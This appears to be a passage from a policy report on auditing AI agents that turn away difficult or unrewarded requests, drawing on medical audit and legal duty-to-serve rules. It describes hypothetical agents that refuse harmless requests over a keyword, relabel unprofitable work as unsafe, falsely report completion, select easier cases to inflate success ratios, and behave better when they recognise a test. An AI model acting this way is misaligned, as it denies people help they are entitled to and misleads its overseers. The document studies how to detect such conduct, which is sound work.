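AI agents are easier to test this way. Rankin and colleagues advise callers to wait at least two weeks before calling the same office again, so that staff do not become suspicious. A tester can send an agent hundreds of versions of a request in an afternoon, each to a fresh instance with no memory of the others.

The tester should start with real requests from the deployer's logs, including ones that the agent accepted. If the sample contained only refused requests, some would succeed on a second try by chance, and the tester might credit the change in wording. Reviewers then rate the hazard of every version without knowing how the agent responded. The test has two parts:

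1. Hold hazard fixed and vary difficulty or reward.
2. Hold difficulty and reward fixed and vary hazard.

In both parts, the tester should vary the order in which facts appear, and should count deflections and false reports of completion as refusals.

Suppose a housing advice service runs an agent for tenants and small landlords and judges it by the share of accepted cases it resolves. The table gives invented refusal rates for four agents, each with a different fault.

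| Request | Overcautious safety rule | Mistaken about ability | Objects to the task | Avoids unrewarding work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rent dispute | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Four-year dispute that counts toward the agent's score | 5% | 38% | 5% | 38% |
| Same four-year dispute, not counted | 5% | 37% | 4% | 9% |
| Simple dispute, but the tenant wants to "kill" the landlord's case | 41% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
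| Simple dispute, but the landlord asks for help | 5% | 4% | 39% | 4% |
| Simple dispute, but the tenant wants a forged receipt | 97% | 96% | 97% | 96% |

The agent with an overcautious rule refuses a harmless request because it contains the word "kill". The agent that objects to the task refuses landlords, although their cases are no harder or more dangerous than tenants' cases. The other two agents both refuse the four-year dispute, so the tester can't tell them apart by difficulty alone, but can by changing the score. When the case no longer counts toward the score, the refusal rate of the agent that avoids unrewarding work falls from 38% to 9%, while the rate of the agent that underestimates itself hardly changes. If the agent that avoids unrewarding work had called the dispute "unsafe", the tester would have strong evidence of relabeling, because its refusals fell while the hazard stayed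 the same.

If each rate were based on 200 different disputes, that 29-point drop would have a standard error of about 4 points, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance. With the same number of cases, a drop from 15% to 10% would be too small to distinguish from chance. The disputes would have to be different because an agent given the same one 200 times might be reacting to some quirk of that file.

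Another reason to vary the reward rather than the difficulty is that a harder case can also be more dangerous for the client. The agent is more likely to make a mistake that leads to someone losing their home, so handing the case to a lawyer may be responsible. Changing only the scoring keeps the danger to the client the same.

The test can miss avoidance that an agent learned in training. Such an agent might refuse hard cases out of habit, whatever it is currently told about its score, and so look like the agent that underestimates itself. To distinguish them, the tester can ask the agent to predict its chance of success and then have it attempt the cases. If it predicts 20% and succeeds 60% of the time, it is probably mistaken about its ability. If it correctly predicts 60% but still declines such cases when given the choice, a mistaken belief is a poor explanation. Comparing versions of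 the model trained under different rewards would give stronger evidence, but usually only the developer can do that.

An agent might also behave better because it recognizes the test. This is less of a problem with ordinary work than with dramatic scenarios. When Souly and colleagues simulated everyday coding tasks, the best model could tell the simulation from real use in only 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were better at spotting sabotage scenarios.

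### Would pressure against excuses weaken proper refusals?

A developer under pressure to eliminate excuses could train its model to refuse fewer requests of every kind, including those it should refuse. Some evidence supports this worry. Pattison and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 models in which those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests (rank correlation 0.89). In their own experiment, Grok-4 helped with 58% of requests to evade indefensible rules, the highest rate of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair ones. A regulator that looked only at refusal rates would reward Grok-4 for both kinds of help.

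The matched-task test avoids this because it compares tasks of equal hazard. In the invented example, the housing service would object to the 29-point gap between two versions of the same dispute. The agent could close that gap and still refuse every request to forge a receipt. If a new version of the agent accepted more long disputes but also forged receipts for a third of the tenants who asked, the last row of the table would show the forgeries.

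The correlation across models also doesn't prove that reducing false refusals must always reduce safety. When helping required no dangerous knowledge, the models in Pattison and colleagues' experiment helped with indefensible rules 33 percentage points more often than with fair ones. The models can therefore tell the two apart to some extent, and developers could build on that ability.

The harder problem is deciding which tasks are equally hazardous. Pattison and colleagues' automated check classified 57.4% of the requests involving indefensible rules as needing dangerous knowledge, and they acknowledge that it may have flagged too many. A developer could exploit this uncertainty by rating hard cases as more dangerous than easy ones. The mislabeling would then occur in the hazard ratings instead of in the agent's refusals. Independent reviewers and a published list of acceptable grounds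 for refusal, like the exceptions to the barristers' cab-rank rule, would make this more difficult.

An agent could also close the gap by refusing simple disputes as often as long ones, so the housing service should check the refusal rates as well as the gap between them. It should also keep the forged-receipt cases in every later round, because training against false refusals may affect proper refusals even when the test does not penalize them.

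## Auditing an agent's case mix from its logs

The matched-task test shows how an agent responds to requests that a tester has chosen and altered. It can't show how many real people the agent turned away last month, or whether they had harder cases than the people it helped. An auditor can find that out from the service's logs, in six steps:

1. List every request that reached the service, including any that the agent never saw.
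2. Grade the difficulty of each request without using the agent's own label.
3. Calculate the share of requests that the agent accepted at each grade.
4. Calculate the observed-to-expected ratio, both for accepted cases and for all requests.
5. Review a sample of the refusals.
6. Rerun declined cases on a copy of the agent and on another model.

### Listing and grading the requests

The list has to start where requests enter the service, before any routing rule or filter. If the furniture shop sends every damage claim straight to staff, the agent's log will show no damage claims and no refusals. For each request, the auditor needs the original text and attachments, the agent's instructions and tools at the time, the response, and some record of the outcome. Repeat visits should count as one case. Otherwise, a tenant whom the agent turned away twice and then helped would appear as two refusals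 and one success.

The agent's own difficulty label is no use, because an agent looks better if it marks the cases it declined as impossible, much as an insurer earns more by upcoding its members. Other agents' results are a sounder basis. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use item response theory, a method from exams such as the American SAT. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and estimates both from a table of which agents solved which tasks. The chance of success is then

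1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

An agent whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 2.2 points above the difficulty succeeds 90% of the time. An audit should set θ to the ability of an average agent.

A real request usually arrives once, at one agent, so there are no results from other agents to show how hard it was. The auditor can get such results by running other agents on the request, but this takes a lot of computation. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) calculate in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that grading the difficulty of 100 tasks with ten attempts each would take 1,000 full runs and about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read). Predicting difficulty from the task's description needs about a twenty-fifth as many tokens.

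Such predictions are still weak. Krsteski and Meyer tried them on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which included coding, mathematics and web navigation. The best predictor's ranking of tasks had a correlation of 0.40 with their actual difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On benchmarks outside its training data, the correlation fell to 0.23. Of the several signals it combined, the most informative came from having one model reason about a task in writing, without attempting it, and measuring how unsure other models were of each next word. The length of the task description was almost useless. A sensible compromise is to grade a sample of requests by actual runs, train a predictor on those, and use it for the rest.

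A firm that sells a grading tool may quote a more flattering figure, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. Krsteski and Meyer found that giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because the scores also reflect which agents are strong. An auditor should therefore check how well a tool ranks requests of the same type. Ge and colleagues also rely on the AUC, but their predictor did better than one that ignores differences between tasks, and it did so on all four coding benchmarks. Some of their predictor's inputs, such as the correct solution, would not exist for a live request.

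An auditor could also estimate how long a person would need for a task, since Ge and colleagues cite evidence that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human completion time. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model read transcripts of coding work and usually came within a factor of two to three of human estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a log scale, though the test had only 34 samples. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate times from software tickets, the correlation was below 0.5, compared with 0.67 for people. Like a declined request, a ticket describes work that nobody has started, so an auditor should expect accuracy closer to Claude's on the tickets.

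If an auditor graded accepted cases from the full transcript and declined ones from the request alone, the agent's own conduct would affect the grades of the accepted cases. A clumsy agent could drag out a simple dispute and get credit for handling a hard one. British heart specialists avoid this problem in their national audit. McAllister, Ludman and colleagues (2016), in *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention*, graded patients only on facts fixed before the procedure, because the operator's decisions can influence anything recorded later. An auditor of agents should grade every request on what was known when it arrived.

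### Two agents with the same ratio

Suppose agents A and B each receive 800 easy requests and 200 hard ones in a month. Both are exactly as skilled as the average agent, which would succeed with 90% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones. A accepts everything and succeeds with 720 easy requests and 100 hard ones, or 82% overall. B declines 150 hard requests, apparently at random, and succeeds with 720 easy requests and 25 hard ones, or 87.6% of the 850 it accepts.

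A business choosing between A and B by success rate would pick B, although B solved 75 fewer problems. Risk adjustment on accepted cases removes B's advantage but does not penalize it for the refusals. An average agent would also have had 745 successes on the cases B accepted, so both agents have a ratio of actual to expected successes of 1.00. B's ratio falls below A's only when the auditor includes the declined requests. An average agent would have had 820 successes on all 1,000 requests, which puts B's ratio at 745/820, or 0.91. B also accepted only 25% of the hard requests, while A accepted all of them.

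B can even improve its figures for accepted cases by declining hard ones. Suppose the 200 hard requests consist of two groups that the auditor cannot tell apart, 100 with a 70% chance of success and 100 with a 30% chance. If B can tell them apart and takes its 50 hard cases from the easier group, it succeeds in 35 instead of 25. The auditor still expects 745 successes but finds 755, a ratio of 1.01.

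| | A | B, taking 50 hard cases at random | B, taking 50 of the less hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 820 of 1,000 | 745 of 850 | 755 of 850 |
| Success rate on accepted cases | 82% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Ratio on accepted cases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Ratio on accepted hard cases only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Ratio over all requests | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Share of hard requests accepted | 100% | 25% | 25% |

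An extra 10 successes in 850 cases could easily be luck. Over 100,000 requests, the same 1% advantage would be far too large to be chance, and B would look like a slightly better agent. The large volumes that make agents easier to audit than surgeons reduce the effect of luck but not bias. The ratio of 1.40 on hard cases is a more useful warning. It might mean that B is unusually good at hard work, but the auditor has reason to doubt that because B declines three quarters of it.

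Unlike the other figures, the ratio over all requests has a denominator that does not depend on which cases the agent takes, so accepting another hard case can never lower it. The ratio also falls when an agent skimps on the cases it accepts. If a third agent accepted all 200 hard requests but gave them so little effort that it solved only 40, its ratio would be 0.93 over all requests and 0.40 on hard cases.

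This measure treats every refusal as a failure, including proper refusals and sensible transfers to staff. An agent that supplies the difficulty grades can also easily cheat. B could grade its 150 declined requests as having no chance of success, which would cut the expected total from 820 to 745 and bring its ratio back to 1.00.

Honest grading errors distort the acceptance rates less. Suppose the auditor's tool wrongly grades 60 of the hard requests as easy and 60 of the easy ones as hard. B would then appear to accept about 48% of hard requests and 94% of easy ones, rather than 25% and 100%. The gap shrinks but remains wide. Random errors tend to narrow a gap rather than create one, so an agent with a large gap can't easily blame the grading, unless the errors are related to its decisions.

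### Reviewing refusals and rerunning declined cases

Reviewers should read each request and decide what a good agent would have done before they see the agent's response. If they read the agent's reason first, they may just agree with it. Suppose they sample 60 of B's 150 refusals and find that 12 were proper, because the request was dangerous or outside the service's remit. That suggests about 30 proper refusals among the 150, give or take 12. Excluding those 30 requests, which do not count as hard cases, B accepted 50 of 170 hard cases, or 29%, and its ratio over all requests rises from 0.91 to 0.93. Reviewers should examine A's handling of similar requests just as closely, because A accepted everything and may have forged some receipts.

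Reviewers can judge whether a request was legitimate, but will often be unsure whether the agent could have handled it. Rerunning the case can answer that. The auditor gives the stored request to a fresh instance of the same model version, with the same instructions and tools, and sees whether it declines again. The auditor then tells another instance to attempt the case, and also gives the case to a different model. The auditor needs to repeat each test several times, because the same model can respond differently to the same request.

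| Copy of the agent | Another model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and succeeds | Any result | The refusal was inconsistent, or a filter outside the model caused it |
| Declines, but succeeds when told to try | Any result | The agent turned away work it could do |
| Fails even when told to try | Succeeds | The case was beyond this agent, which should have passed it on |
| Fails even when told to try | Fails | The case may be impossible, or the records incomplete |

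The second row does not show why the agent declined. That takes the matched-task test.

Reruns can also expose the hidden selection that raised B's ratio to 1.01, even if the auditor does not know what B saw in the cases it chose. If B had taken its 50 hard cases at random, a copy of B should succeed in about half of the 150 that B declined, the same rate as B achieved on those it accepted. If B took the easier of the hard cases, it succeeded in 70% of them, while the copy would succeed in only 65 of the other 150, or 43%. The difference of 27 points has a standard error of about 8, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

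An auditor can come close to observing what an agent would have achieved on a task it declined by running the task repeatedly on a copy of the agent. If the copy succeeds, the service can still offer the result to the person it turned away. Surgery has no equivalent. A patient whom a surgeon turned down in March may be sicker by June, may have had the operation elsewhere, or may have died. Nobody can operate on the same patient ten times to estimate the chance of survival, and a second surgeon differs from the first in skill. Researchers can follow patients who were turned away, or compare bypass patients with everyone at risk, as Dranove and colleagues did, but they can't observe what the first surgeon would have achieved.

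Running the declined cases costs little for many tasks. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running an agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, at $350 to $500, or at most a dollar per task. If B's 150 declined cases were about as long as those repairs, running each one ten times would cost at most $1,500.

Recreating the original situation is harder. The auditor needs a snapshot of the original files and databases, and a closed environment so that the rerun doesn't send real emails or issue real refunds. If the case involves a conversation, another model has to play the customer. In the simulations by Souly and colleagues, the model in that role sometimes changed the task. Many outcomes also can't be replayed. A test suite can check a software repair, but nobody can say for certain how a landlord would have answered a letter that the agent never wrote.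 Developers also withdraw old model versions, and a rerun after the withdrawal would test a different model unless the developer kept the old weights available for audits.

### Why a badly calibrated grade makes hard cases dangerous

All the ratios depend on the expected success rates, and in the British heart audit these were wrong. McAllister and colleagues studied percutaneous coronary intervention, a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries. The audit had relied on a risk model built from patients treated between 2001 and 2003. Treatment had changed since then, and by the time of their study the model consistently predicted more risk than patients faced. It still separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones reasonably well, so checking only how it ranked patients would have missed the problem.

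They built their replacement model from 336,433 procedures performed from 2007 to 2011 and tested it on procedures from 2012. They took particular care over the most dangerous cases. Among patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood, 29.3% died within 30 days, compared with 1.3% of the others. McAllister and colleagues point out that if a model predicts too little risk for such patients, a cardiologist who treats them will look incompetent and learn to avoid them.

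Suppose a cardiologist with average results treats 100 patients, 20 of them in shock. About seven will die. If the model estimated the risk of death in shock at 15% rather than the true 29%, it would predict only four deaths, and the cardiologist would appear to lose 70% more patients than expected. A colleague of equal skill who treated no patients in shock would look average.

The same error would reverse the comparison between A and B on accepted cases. If the auditor thought that hard requests had a 70% chance of success when they really had 50%, A would have 820 successes against an expected 860, a ratio of 0.95. B would have a ratio of 0.99 because it accepted fewer hard cases, each of which would add 0.7 to expected successes but on average only 0.5 to actual ones. Over all requests, the ratios would be 0.95 for A and 0.87 for B, so that measure would still favor A.

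Expected success rates will probably drift faster for AI agents than for heart patients. A baseline fitted to last year's models will be too low for this year's, and nearly every agent will look better than average. A more dangerous error can arise when a deployer removes a tool, such as the authority to issue refunds, and damage claims become harder to resolve than their grade indicates. The auditor should rerun a fixed sample of requests on current models whenever the models or tools change.

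British heart specialists leave cases out of published results when no adequate risk model exists for them. McAllister and colleagues excluded patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, both from the model and from published results, so that doctors would not avoid treating them. Surgeons' reports omitted emergency heart surgery because the existing model performed badly for those operations. An auditor of agents could likewise leave ungradable requests out of the ratio, but should still publish how many there were and how many the agent accepted, because otherwise an agent could turn them all away without anyone noticing.

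Auditors also need an independent source for outcomes. McAllister and colleagues took data on deaths from national statistics because hospitals varied widely in how completely they reported complications. The equivalent for the furniture shop would be its refund ledger. The agent's closing message would be a poor substitute. The vendor's count of resolutions would be too, because some vendors bill for customers who gave up without saying so.

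### What the logs leave out

Even detailed logs contain nothing about people who never asked. Figures published by Anthropic indicate how much this can matter. In METR's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. In records of real use, it had the same success rate on tasks of about 3.5 hours through Anthropic's API and about 19 hours on its chat service. Anthropic says this is because users can break a long task into steps and correct mistakes, and because they bring tasks that they are confident will work.

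An agent that turns people away can raise its acceptance rate by discouraging others from asking. Suppose an agent accepts 50 of the 200 hard disputes people bring to it each month. Word then spreads that it is useless for hard disputes, and people bring only 80 a month. If it still accepts 50, its acceptance rate rises from 25% to 63%, although it helps no more people than before. An auditor can guard against this by comparing the number of requests in the logs with an outside count, such as the number of eviction cases in the local courts.

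Other cases reach the service but not the agent because a safety filter or routing rule intercepts them, and analysts may remove more later. When Anthropic studied a million conversations from November 2025, it excluded those flagged as potential safety violations. That is reasonable in a study of how people use AI at work, but an audit that did the same would discard any requests that the agent had relabeled as unsafe and the flagging system had also flagged.

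The developer and the deployer may each hold part of the record. Requests through Anthropic's API are not linked to earlier exchanges, so Anthropic analyzes them as isolated pairs of input and output. A developer in that position could see a refusal without knowing whether the agent did the task a minute later or the customer gave up. The deployer can follow the whole conversation, but may not know about changes to the model or its filters.

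The model's reasoning is of limited use to an auditor because some developers give deployers only a summary of it, and it often omits what influenced the model. None of the six steps relies on the agent's account of its motives, although reviewers may find a lead to test there.

Finally, the company under audit usually keeps the records. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that ordinary software logs capture an agent's actions well enough, but a regulator may want proof six months later that nobody has changed them. The company can provide this proof by sending an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which will no longer match if anyone edits the log. The fingerprint can't detect requests that were never logged. To check for those, the auditor can send the service 100 requests of its own and see how many appear in the log. If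 only 92 do, the log is missing about 8% of similar requests, and the auditor can check whether the missing ones were mostly hard.

A rule for missing data also helps. When a hospital leaves a risk factor blank, McAllister and colleagues assume that the patient didn't have it. The hospital then gets no credit for a difficult case, so it has a reason to keep better records. A deployer, by contrast, benefits if the details of a hard case it refused disappear. The auditor should therefore count a refusal with no surviving details as the refusal of a hard case.

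### What the law requires companies to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The article does not require a list of every request or refusal. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

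The EU AI Act requires developers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same duty for deployers. Data protection law can override the minimum in both cases. Authorities can obtain a developer's logs on a reasoned request, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 21*. Six months is short for an audit of case mix, because a case such as an eviction dispute may last longer and its log could be deleted before the auditor learns the outcome.

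These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit checks, education, and the pricing of life and health insurance among the Annex III areas. The logging duty would therefore cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not the furniture shop's agent and probably not the tenants' assistant.

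Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Whether an agent stays exempt may depend on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant design change.

The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly. For those systems, the Office can order companies to retain data and explain how the systems work, and it can appoint independent auditors. A company that gives it incomplete or misleading information faces a fine. These powers would suit an audit of case mix, but the Office may use them only to check compliance with the Act, which has no rule against cream-skimming as such.

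In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would require some agents to keep real-time records of "actions taken on the user's behalf". It covers agents that people authorize to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) reports that Warner released the draft on June 29, 2026, and that as of July 1 nobody had formally introduced it in Congress.

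The draft would give users access to their own records, except those they had told the agent to delete. This would help a person with a complaint more than an auditor, who needs to compare thousands of people. A refusal may not count as an "action taken", so an agent could comply while keeping no record of the requests it declined. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to identify or write standards for auditable records of agents' actions, and could fix this by including refusals. To keep auditors independent, the draft would bar certification bodies from getting most of their revenue from any single agent company or large platform.

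A law for case-mix audits would need to add little to either text. It would require that each request be logged when it arrives, that the log record whether the agent, a filter or a person dealt with it, and that the entry be kept until some months after the case closed.

### Auditing without exposing users

Longer retention would put users' privacy at risk, since a tenant's file may contain medical letters and bank statements. Developers can study conversations without staff reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the results of such analysis, describes one system for doing this, Anthropic's Clio. One model extracts a short description of each request, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar descriptions and removes small groups. Another model summarizes each remaining group, and a final one grades the summary for privacy on a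 scale of 1 to 5.

Anthropic uses this kind of analysis to measure several things an audit needs. In its November 2025 data, Claude estimated that the average chat request would take a person 3.1 hours without AI, and that 67% of the tasks succeeded. The estimated success rate was 78% for managing personal life and 61% for software development. Anthropic repeated the analysis on February 2026 data, so regular measurement at scale is feasible. However, Claude was judging its own conversations, and an independent auditor should not accept an agent's assessment of itself.

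Privacy filters also tend to remove rare cases. Anthropic drops any table cell with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 user accounts, and it requires at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts for each group of similar requests. B's 150 declined requests would be too few to form such a group. If the auditor divided them evenly among a dozen types of dispute, each type would have 12 or 13 requests and would be dropped from the tables.

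Differential privacy could protect people without this loss. It adds random noise to published results so that including or excluding any one conversation changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. *Urania* (2025) describes a system with this kind of formal guarantee and reports that earlier tools for summarizing chatbot conversations lacked one. The method suits acceptance rates because they are calculated from simple counts. If the factor is limited to about 2.7, a common setting, the noise in B's count of 50 accepted hard cases would typically be one or two cases, so the published rate would still be close to 25%.

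Adding noise can't keep a refusal private from a reviewer who has to read it, or a case private from an auditor who reruns it. Sending a tenant's file to another company's model would also disclose it to that company. The auditor could do this work on the deployer's systems, with a second model running there, and take away only the counts.

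## Writing a duty to serve

An audit can show that a deployer's agent turned away most of its hard cases, but turning them away is misconduct only if a rule required the deployer to take them. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide who must serve, what triggers the duty, which exceptions to allow and what happens to those who break it. The rules for hospitals, barristers and health insurers differ greatly on these points.

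### Three duties to serve

The US Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) in 1986, after widely reported cases in which emergency departments delayed or denied care to uninsured patients. The act requires a hospital to examine anyone who comes to its emergency department seeking care, stabilize any emergency condition it finds, and arrange a proper transfer if the patient needs a specialist it lacks (Ahmed, Reichert and colleagues, 2025, *Civil Monetary Penalties from Violations of the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act*). A hospital that has the specialist and the space may not refuse the transfer, according to HHS-OIG, the inspector general of the US health department.

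Barristers are the courtroom specialists of England and Wales, and clients usually hire them through another lawyer, a solicitor. The cab-rank rule, reprinted in the Legal Services Board's *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023), requires a self-employed barrister to accept a solicitor's instructions if the case suits the barrister's experience, seniority and field. The barrister must accept whoever the client is and whatever the barrister thinks of the client's guilt or cause.

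In insurance, the duty to serve is called guaranteed issue. Under the US Affordable Care Act, an insurer that sells individual or group health policies in a state must accept everyone there who applies, sick or healthy. Payments between insurers help make this affordable. An insurer can refuse applicants if its network of doctors has no room, but it must then refuse them regardless of their health, and it may not sell new policies in that area for 180 days.

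| | EMTALA | Cab-rank rule | Guaranteed issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must serve | Hospitals that take part in Medicare and have an emergency department | Self-employed barristers and some who work in regulated firms | Insurers selling individual or group health policies |
| Trigger | A person arrives and seeks care | A solicitor sends suitable instructions | A person or employer applies during an enrollment period |
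| Main exceptions | Transfer to a hospital with the right specialist | Competence, conflicts of interest, diary, fee, credit risk, foreign work | Applicant outside the service area; no room in the network; too little capital |
| Penalty | Fines and loss of Medicare funding | Professional discipline, up to disbarment | $100 a day for each person affected, adjusted for inflation |

The capacity exceptions differ in how well they discourage false claims, which matters for AI agents. An insurer that says it is full must turn away healthy customers as well as sick ones, so it has little reason to lie, whereas a barrister who claims a full diary turns away only the unwanted case.

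### How often hospitals pay for refusing patients

Regulators issued 2,118 citations for EMTALA violations between 2005 and 2014, and more than a quarter of US hospitals received at least one, according to *Penalties for Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act Violations Involving Obstetrical Emergencies*. Fines are much rarer: *Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) 2002-15*, a review of the inspector general's settlements, counted 192, or about 14 a year among more than 4,000 hospitals. That is roughly one settlement for every 15 citations, although the periods only partly overlap. The average hospital settlement was $33,435. The government can also cut a hospital off from Medicare, which could force it to close, but the review found no hospital that had lost federal payment.

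*Examining EMTALA in the era of the patient protection and Affordable Care* gives another count, in which settlements fell from 46 in 2002 to 6 in 2015. The decline could mean that hospitals behaved better or that the inspector general pursued fewer of them.

Psychiatric hospitals are a more worrying case because recorded violations have rarely led to penalties. Becker's Hospital Review's *EMTALA violations go unpunished at some psych hospitals* reports more than 300 violations since 2010. Hospitals sent suicidal patients away, screened out the uninsured and rejected "frequent flyers" whom staff already knew. Since 2019, the inspector general had issued only three penalties against such hospitals, totaling $427,000.

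Enforcement depends largely on complaints, as Legis1 notes, and a person in a psychiatric crisis is poorly placed to make one. Enforcement is also slow. HHS-OIG's *Flowers Hospital Agreed to Pay $150,000 for Allegedly Violating Patient Dumping Statute* (2025) announced a settlement in July 2025 over conduct in May 2021.

The maximum fine of $136,886 per violation deters less than its size suggests, because a violator may escape it. In the worked example at the start, a penalty of just over 2.4 was enough to deter refusal if it was certain. If only one refusal in 15 led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed 36. A regulator that sampled an agent's logs, rather than waiting for complaints, could catch more refusals and so set smaller fines.

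### The dispute over the cab-rank rule

The cab-rank rule has many more exceptions than EMTALA. A barrister may decline if the case would mean canceling another commitment or working outside ordinary hours, if the solicitor is a bad credit risk, or if nobody has offered a "proper fee", which depends partly on the length and difficulty of the case. A barrister may also decline any no-win, no-fee case, so the rule doesn't help a client who has no money and a claim that is unlikely to succeed.

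Flood and Hviid (2013), in *The Cab Rank Rule*, argued that these exceptions leave almost nothing of the rule. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of the legal professions, commissioned the report. They drew on 15 interviews and on a remark by the judge Lord Steyn that a barrister can raise the fee within limits and has a clerk who may not welcome unwanted work. One clerk told them he had not thought about the rule for twenty years.

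In their view, notorious defendants have little trouble finding a barrister, because a famous case brings publicity, and barristers now avoid unprofitable clients instead. Their best example concerns defendants who choose trial in the higher criminal court and then plead guilty on or before the first day. The defense barrister received a fixed £203, which covered every earlier hearing and all the preparation. Several clerks said that, despite the rule, they steered their barristers away from such work where they could, which is cream-skimming in the strict sense.

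Flood and Hviid also wrote that the rule had never led to a disciplinary finding, but their own note on methods cites a 2006 newspaper report of one. Mark Mullins, a barrister who refused to represent a gay man in an immigration case, received a reprimand and a £1,000 bill for costs. Roy and Passmore (2013), in *Research into efficacy of the Bar Standards Board cab rank rule*, told the Legal Services Board that the barristers' regulator and professional body had given the researchers no example of enforcement, but that the Board had since found one from 2006.

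The regulator, the Bar Standards Board, published *The “Cab Rank Rule”*, a reply by three commercial barristers. They had the regulator's database searched and found six complaints. Three had failed, one had closed without action, one was still open, and the Mullins complaint had succeeded. They argued that a rule can be useful even if it produces few complaints, since barristers may be obeying it, and all three could remember taking a case because of it. The barrister Sydney Kentridge made a related point for the Bar Council, the professional body. The Law Gazette quotes him as saying that the professors had seen only that breaches are hard to detect, and had concluded that breaches must occur.

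The three barristers proposed measuring success differently, by whether anyone fails to find representation. They knew of nobody who had. That test is too weak, because they say elsewhere in the same paper that the rule exists to give people the lawyer of their choice, and the rule would pass the test even if a client had to settle for a third choice.

Some evidence suggests that the rule changes behavior. After a call for evidence in October 2014, the Bar Standards Board's consultation *The Cab Rank Rule* reported that solicitors rarely had to invoke the rule, but that its existence more often led barristers to accept cases they might not have wanted. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, thought it made a difference in very few cases. Legal Futures' *Bar Council* reported that the Bar Council's chair said in 2023 that barristers who called its ethics helpline quite often learned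 that they could not decline a case. Both pieces of evidence come from barristers describing their own profession, which has a stake in the answer.

The Legal Services Board returned to the question that October in a discussion paper. According to Legal Futures' *“Relatively straightforward” for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*, the paper found that a barrister could fairly easily avoid a client by invoking an exception, and that the client, who cannot see the barrister's diary, could seldom check whether it applied. The Legal Services Board's *Chair’s Blog* (2023) then asked whether the rule might be better described as a principle than as a regulation with disciplinary consequences, but left the matter to the profession and its regulator.

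Kentridge is right that the difficulty of detecting breaches does not prove that they occur, but it does not prove compliance either. The two sides disagreed about which cases barristers declined and whether their diaries were really full, and nobody had recorded either. The regulator does punish misconduct it can prove. Legal Cheek's *Huge increase in complaints about barristers’ social media posts* (2026) reports that tribunals upheld allegations in 23 of 28 cases in 2025–26 and disbarred nine barristers, for misconduct of all kinds. A drafter who wants an enforceable duty should pay more attention to who has to prove what than to the size of the sanction.

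### Rules already written for AI

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a January report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes a law that resembles a duty to serve. It would forbid model developers to discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, access or quality. Ramzanali and Rajan compare it to net neutrality and to the old duty of English innkeepers. Their main example is Windsurf, whose coding tool ran on several developers' models. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the company less than a week's notice before ending its direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

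The proposal protects businesses that buy access to a model. A tenant with a four-year rent dispute is not one of those customers, and would gain nothing if the developer treated every housing charity alike, because a model that avoided difficult disputes for all of them would still be neutral. A charity that took on harder cases than its rivals might complain if it had to pay more, but the developer could answer that the charity and its rivals were not similarly situated.

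Parts of the draft are still worth borrowing. It would make developers publish their policies on denying service and stop them from reserving scarce computing power for companies in which they have a stake. Its security exception, however, is misworded. It provides that nothing in the law shall "require" a developer to protect against malicious or fraudulent activity, but Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that a developer may refuse access in order to protect against it.

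AI developers' written rules address the user's problem more directly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that unhelpful answers have downsides and are not a safe default. It warns against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, and against quietly doing a watered-down version of a task. If Claude declines, it should make that clear, though it need not give its reasons. By default, it should also tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had a similar rule against presenting deliberately weaker work as the model's best.

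These documents cover skimping and silent refusal better than the cab-rank rule does. But they are instructions to a model, and a user the model turns away cannot enforce them. They also let the deployer restrict the model to certain tasks for ordinary business reasons. The furniture shop's rule that sends damage claims to a slow queue would not breach either document. Because Claude may decline without giving a reason, an outsider would often have none to test.

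### Which exceptions should an AI agent have?

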